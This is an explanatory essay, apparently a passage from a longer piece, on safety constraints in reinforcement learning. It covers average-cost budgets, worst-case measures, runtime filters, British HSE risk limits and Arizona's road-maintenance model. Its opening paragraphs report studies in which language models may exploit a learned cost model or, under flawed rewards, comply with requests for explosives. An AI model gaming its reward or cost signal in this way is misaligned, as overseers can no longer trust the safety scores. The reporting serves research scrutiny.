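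There is some evidence of this in RLHF. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) shows examples of language models trained on flawed reward models complying with requests for explosives and ransom notes. These were selected examples, and the flawed score was a reward, not a cost. Peng and colleagues rescaled both training signals partly because a language model might otherwise produce meaningless text that scores well.

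Their results also show a possible sign that the cost model was exploited. Safe RLHF cut Alpaca-7B's unsafe responses from 56% to 9% according to the cost model, but only from 76% to 49% according to GPT-4o. Exploitation would produce such a gap, but so would a cost model that works poorly on unfamiliar prompts, and most of the prompts in the GPT-4o test came from other datasets. Peng and colleagues consider the two evaluations consistent and see no overfitting. The evaluations do rank the two methods in the same order, but they differ greatly on the size of the improvement. Scoring the same responses with both judges, before and after training, would help to separate the two explanations.

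Dai and colleagues reduced the risk by collecting new judgements of the current language model's responses in every round and training a new cost model on them. Their final figure of 2.5% came from human annotators, which is good evidence that the improvement was not just an artefact of the cost model. Later users of the released models do not always collect new judgements. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains a small language model with the released reward and cost models, neither of which was trained on the small model's responses.

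## What an average limit permits and who sets it

Researchers chose both Safety Gym's budget of 25 unsafe steps and Safe RLHF's limit of −3 on the average harm score. Training could not have supplied either number, because it shows how much reward each policy earns and how much cost it incurs, but not how much cost people are willing to accept. Two owners of identical buildings with identical robots could reasonably choose different limits.

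### What a tighter budget costs

Suppose the delivery robot has four policies and can choose between them at random at the start of each shift.

| Policy | Parcels per shift | Contacts per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 0 |
| Normal | 8 | 1 |
| Hurried | 10 | 3 |
| Reckless | 11 | 8 |

Let V(d) be the highest expected return within a budget of d contacts. Then V(0) = 5, V(1) = 8, V(3) = 10 and V(8) = 11. With a budget of 2, the robot does best by choosing the normal and hurried policies equally often, which gives 9 parcels. A graph of V against d rises by 3 parcels per contact at first, then by 1, then by 0.2, and is flat beyond 8.

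The slope of this curve is the Lagrange multiplier. Take the budget of 2 and charge the robot one parcel per contact. The careful policy now scores 5, the normal and hurried policies both score 7, and the reckless one scores 3. Since nothing scores above 7, a policy with J_c contacts can earn at most 7 + J_c parcels. The line 7 + d therefore never falls below the curve, and it meets the curve at d = 2, so the two have the same slope there. In general, if λ is the multiplier for a budget d, then for any other budget d′

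V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ(d′ − d)

At a corner of the curve, such as d = 3, any price from 0.2 to 1 satisfies this.

The curve shows that tightening the limit from two contacts to one means giving up one parcel, and tightening it from one to none means giving up three more. It does not show which limit to choose, since a hospital might give up the three parcels to avoid the last contact and a warehouse might not.

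A designer who chooses a budget of 3 contacts per shift implicitly values a contact at between 0.2 and 1 parcel, so the designer should arguably just set a penalty per contact instead. With a penalty of 0.4 parcels, the robot would choose the same hurried policy. The two approaches differ once conditions change. Suppose the building becomes busier and every policy makes twice as many contacts. With the penalty, the robot keeps the hurried policy and makes 6 contacts per shift. With the budget, it still makes 3, and its deliveries fall from 10 to 8.5. The budget is better if people care about the number of contacts, and the penalty is better if they care about how many deliveries are given up to avoid each one.

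### One unit of cost a day

A budget on average cost also allows the cost to come in steady small amounts or in rare large ones. Suppose a controller runs a factory's waste treatment, and the cost is the amount of solvent that reaches a river, with a budget of 1 kg a day on average. One policy releases 1 kg every day. Another has a 1% chance each day of releasing 100 kg and otherwise releases nothing, so its expected cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1 kg a day. Both policies are feasible, even though the river might dilute 1 kg harmlessly and 100 kg could kill its fish. The controller will choose whichever saves more money.

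Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to average limits for this reason in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. The second policy is also hard to detect in testing, because it has a 74% chance of getting through a 30-day trial without any release.

One remedy is to change the cost signal and keep the average. If damage grows with the square of the release, the designer can use the squared release as the cost. The steady policy then has an average cost of 1 a day, and the other policy has an average cost of 0.01 × 100² = 100, so a budget of 1 excludes the second policy. This requires someone to know how damage grows with the size of a release.

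### Limits on steps, totals and worst cases

The other remedy is to limit something other than the average. Let C_t be the release on day t. The strictest limit applies to every step:

P(C_t ≤ b) = 1 for every t

With b = 1, this constraint allows the steady policy and rules out the risky one. Wachi and colleagues also list a weaker version, E[C_t] ≤ b for every t, which limits only the expected cost at each step. With the same b, it allows both policies, because the risky one has an expected release of 1 kg each day.

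A designer can instead limit the probability of exceeding a total over T days:

P(C_1 + … + C_T > b) ≤ δ

Here the result depends heavily on b. Over 30 days the steady policy always releases 30 kg, while the risky policy has a 26% chance of releasing 100 kg or more. With b = 25 and δ = 0.3, the limit rejects the steady policy and accepts the risky one. With b = 50 and δ = 0.1, it does the reverse. The limit also ignores the size of the excess, so a release of 10,000 kg would count the same as one of 100 kg.

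Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take account of size. It is the average cost over the worst share α of cases:

CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over v of v + E[max(C − v, 0)] / α

For α = 0.05, the worst 5% of the risky policy's days consist of the 1% with a release of 100 kg and another 4% with none, so the average is 20 kg. The formula gives the same answer at v = 0, since 1 / 0.05 = 20. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and with α = 0.01 it is 100 kg. Eckel and colleagues use a simpler definition, the average of all costs at or above the (1 − α) quantile. The two definitions agree when costs vary continuously, but they differ here because the 95% quantile of the risky policy is zero, so the simpler definition averages over every day and gives 1 kg.

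| Measure | 1 kg every day | 1% daily chance of 100 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Average release per day | 1 kg | 1 kg |
| Largest release in a day | 1 kg | 100 kg |
| Chance of more than 25 kg in 30 days | 100% | 26% |
| Chance of more than 50 kg in 30 days | 0% | 26% |
| Average of the worst 5% of days | 1 kg | 20 kg |

Average limits remain popular partly because a Lagrange multiplier can turn them into a penalty in the reward. Wachi and colleagues note that this requires the reward and cost to have the same discount factor. Limits on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state are harder to convert this way, and most methods for them rely on approximations or extra assumptions.

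Eckel and colleagues propose measuring how long breaches last. For each training run, they divide the longest unbroken stretch of steps with a cost by the length of the run. They take the highest value in each batch and average these values over a period of training. In their example, an agent tries to get close to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone. Two paths have similar total costs, but one stays in the zone for 8 steps in a row and the other for at most 3. The researchers consider the first path more harmful and less informative, since an agent learns more about the zone's boundary by crossing it briefly.

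This measures safety during training and is not a limit the agent has to meet. It also makes sense only if duration matters more than size. Over 100 days, the steady solvent policy has an unbroken stretch of 100 days and scores 1, the worst possible value. A single release of 100 kg scores 0.01.

### From a total budget to single decisions

Several papers from 2026 start with a total budget and work out what the agent may do at each step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* adds a filter to a driving policy after training. If B is the total budget, C_t the cost so far and T the number of steps, the filter allows an action at step t only if its cost is at most

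(B − C_t) / (T − t)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In dense or fast-changing traffic, the filter multiplies this limit by a factor below 1. If an action costs too much, the car takes a safer one.

With a budget of 10 over 100 steps, the first limit is 0.1. If the first 50 steps cost only 2, the limit rises to 8/50 = 0.16. A car that always obeys the filter uses at most an equal share of the remaining budget at each step, so the limit before the traffic adjustment never falls. It falls only after a step exceeds its own limit, for example because no permitted action existed, although the paper describes the filter as tightening when costs build up. The formula also works badly for indicator costs. With the same budget and no traffic adjustment, it forbids every breach until about the last ten steps and then allows one at each step.

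In four simulated driving tasks, the filter cut the average collision rate from 0.082 to 0.007, even though the cars often drove closer to other vehicles. The baseline was the same policy without a filter, so the result does not show how much the budget formula improves on a simple fixed threshold.

Like McMahan and Zhu, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, make the budget part of the agent's state, but they allow an action if some later behaviour could keep the expected future cost within the remaining budget. When outcomes are certain, the agent can subtract each cost from the budget as it occurs. When outcomes are random, this can fail. Suppose the budget is 5, and an action leads with equal probability to a state where the agent can avoid all further cost or to one where it must incur at least 10. The expected cost is 5, so the action is allowed. In the bad state,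 the agent has 5 left and needs 10. In the good state, it may use up the 5 to gain extra reward, which raises the average cost to 7.5. To stay within the budget on average, the agent would have to reserve 10 for the bad state and nothing for the good one. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a quantity other than the exact remaining budget when outcomes are random. They tested the approach on ship navigation in the Singapore Strait, where the agent learns from records of past voyages because trial and error with real ships would be too dangerous.

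In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) limit the cost that actually occurs in each round, and not its expected value. Their setting is a series of separate decisions, such as choosing a dose for each patient. A larger dose raises both the expected side effects and their unpredictability. If g is the strength of the dose from 0 to 1, m the expected toxicity at full strength, κ a bound on the size of the noise and τ the toxicity limit, a dose is safe with probability at least 1 − δ when

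g × (m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

Suppose m = 0.5, κ = 0.2 and τ = 0.5. A limit on expected toxicity allows the full dose, although random variation will often push the actual toxicity above 0.5. With δ = 0.01, the square root is about 3.03 and the bracket about 1.11, so the strongest permitted dose is 0.45.

Across ten values of the limit, Dragazis and Pacchiano's method exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limited the expected cost. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair because the second method worked as intended. The extra safety requires a lower dose, which in the example gives less than half the expected benefit.

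### Spending the whole budget

Under any of these limits, as under an ordinary average, the agent gains nothing by leaving part of its budget unused. With a budget of 2 contacts, the delivery robot makes exactly 2, although it could halve them by giving up one parcel. It also has no reason to avoid contacts that earn nothing, as long as it stays within the budget. In the example of two shifts with the same deliveries, one with no contacts and one with five, both shifts would be equally good solutions under a budget of 5.

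British law generally conflicts with the Safety Gym paper's defence of this, which is that safety levels off beyond some point. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", even when they are already below official limits.

The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may leave out a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In its guidance for inspectors, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds that the disproportion may have to be larger when the risk is greater, but it gives no formula. Suppose a guard costs £30,000 and prevents injuries valued at £20,000. An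 employer who simply compared costs and benefits would leave it out, but would struggle to show that a ratio of 1.5 is grossly disproportionate.

### British limits on the risk of death

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) combines this duty with numerical limits. It divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, and suggests boundaries between these categories for risks of death.

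| Boundary | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Highest tolerable risk for a worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Highest tolerable risk for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Upper end of broadly acceptable risk, for anyone | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Highest tolerable frequency of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |

In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438. An agent that managed building sites with a budget of 1 in 1,000 could let that risk grow 21-fold if doing so raised output. Under the British rule, the employer would still have to take every reasonably practicable precaution. A constrained decision process could imitate this by keeping the limit and also subtracting a price for the risk that remains:

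maximise J_r − λJ_c subject to J_c ≤ d

Here the penalty weight λ would have to exceed the ordinary value of the harm, because the law gives safety extra weight in the comparison. The designer then needs both a fixed penalty and a limit, which serve different purposes.

The argument that safety levels off holds for some hazardous substances but not others, as HSE's treatment of them in 2001 shows. Britain then had two kinds of exposure limit. If scientists could identify a level with minimal risk to health, employers had to keep exposure down to about that level. If a substance had serious effects and no identifiable safe level, employers had to keep exposure below a maximum and then reduce it as far as was reasonably practicable. An ordinary budget suits the first kind of substance, but for the second it would allow exposure to stay at the maximum.

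The accident limit in the table also addresses rare, large breaches. Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant and each has a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, the highest tolerable level. On average, one person would die every ten years. If the deaths came 50 at a time, the same average would mean one accident every 500 years, ten times as often as the accident limit allows. HSE's guidance for inspectors explains that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. A limit on the average alone is therefore not enough, even if the cost signal counts deaths perfectly.

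HSE describes such boundaries as the outcome of deliberation and negotiation that reflect people's values and what is practicable, so they do not come from accident data alone. One in a million is tiny beside the overall risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. The accident limit came from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risks there, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. HSE treats the numbers as guidelines and says that the limits on individual risk rarely decide a case, because most industries keep risks well below them and public concern often matters more.

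HSE published the framework for nuclear power stations in 1988 and still relies on it. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its guidance for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

### Bad roads in Arizona

Arizona's highway department used a limit of this kind to decide which roads to repair. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes a model for choosing maintenance for each mile of a 7,400-mile network. The objective was to spend as little as possible while meeting limits on the condition of the roads.

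The department surveyed the network every year, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Pavement Management Rehabilitation Programming* (1983). A meter in a moving vehicle measured roughness in inches per mile, and a crew estimated how much of the surface had cracked.

| Condition | Roughness (inches per mile) | Cracked area |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Under 165 | Under 10% |
| Fair | 165 to 255 | 10% to 30% |
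| Poor | Over 255 | Over 30% |

The department set the roughness levels with help from a panel that rated roads from 0 to 5. The model combined these levels with the recent change in cracking and the expected time until new cracks appeared, which gave 120 possible conditions. It also divided roads into nine categories by traffic and climate, since both affect how fast a surface wears out.

A standard then had two parts: a minimum share of roads in acceptable condition and a maximum share in unacceptable condition. Let x(s, a) be the share of miles in condition s that receive treatment a, and k(s, a) the cost of that treatment per mile. In simplified form, the problem for one category of road is

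minimise the sum of k(s, a) × x(s, a)

subject to: share of acceptable miles ≥ A, and share of unacceptable miles ≤ U

Further equations describe how roads deteriorate with each treatment. *20/30 Hindsight*, a 1996 paper on a later version of the system, confirms that the department solved the problem by linear programming, a standard method for problems in which the objective and all the limits are weighted sums. Randomised policies are easy to use here. If the best policy is to resurface a certain kind of road with probability 2/3, the department can resurface two of every three such miles.

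The model could not determine A and U. A maximum of 5% across the whole network, for instance, would allow 370 poor miles, and the same 370 could stay poor every year. Arizona reduced this problem by setting different standards for different levels of traffic, so that good roads in quiet areas could not offset bad ones on busy routes. Roads that score 260 and 400 inches per mile also receive the same grade, so improving a road from 400 to 260 does not help meet the roughness standard.

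In its first year, 1980–81, the system saved $14 million, almost a third of the state's budget for preserving roads, and Golabi and colleagues forecast savings of $101 million over the next four years. These figures depend on the standards. If the standards had tolerated a higher share of poor roads, the state could have saved more by leaving drivers with rougher roads.

The system could also find the best road condition for a given budget. Running it with several standards or budgets traces a curve like V(d), with money in place of parcels. The Federal Highway Administration considered this information invaluable for dealing with state legislatures and the public, because it shows what each level of service costs.

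Johnson, Connor and Kulkarni describe a similar system that Alaska later adopted. Its management committees, which included directors and commissioners, set the target road conditions and the budgets. Separate technical committees supplied and reviewed the data.
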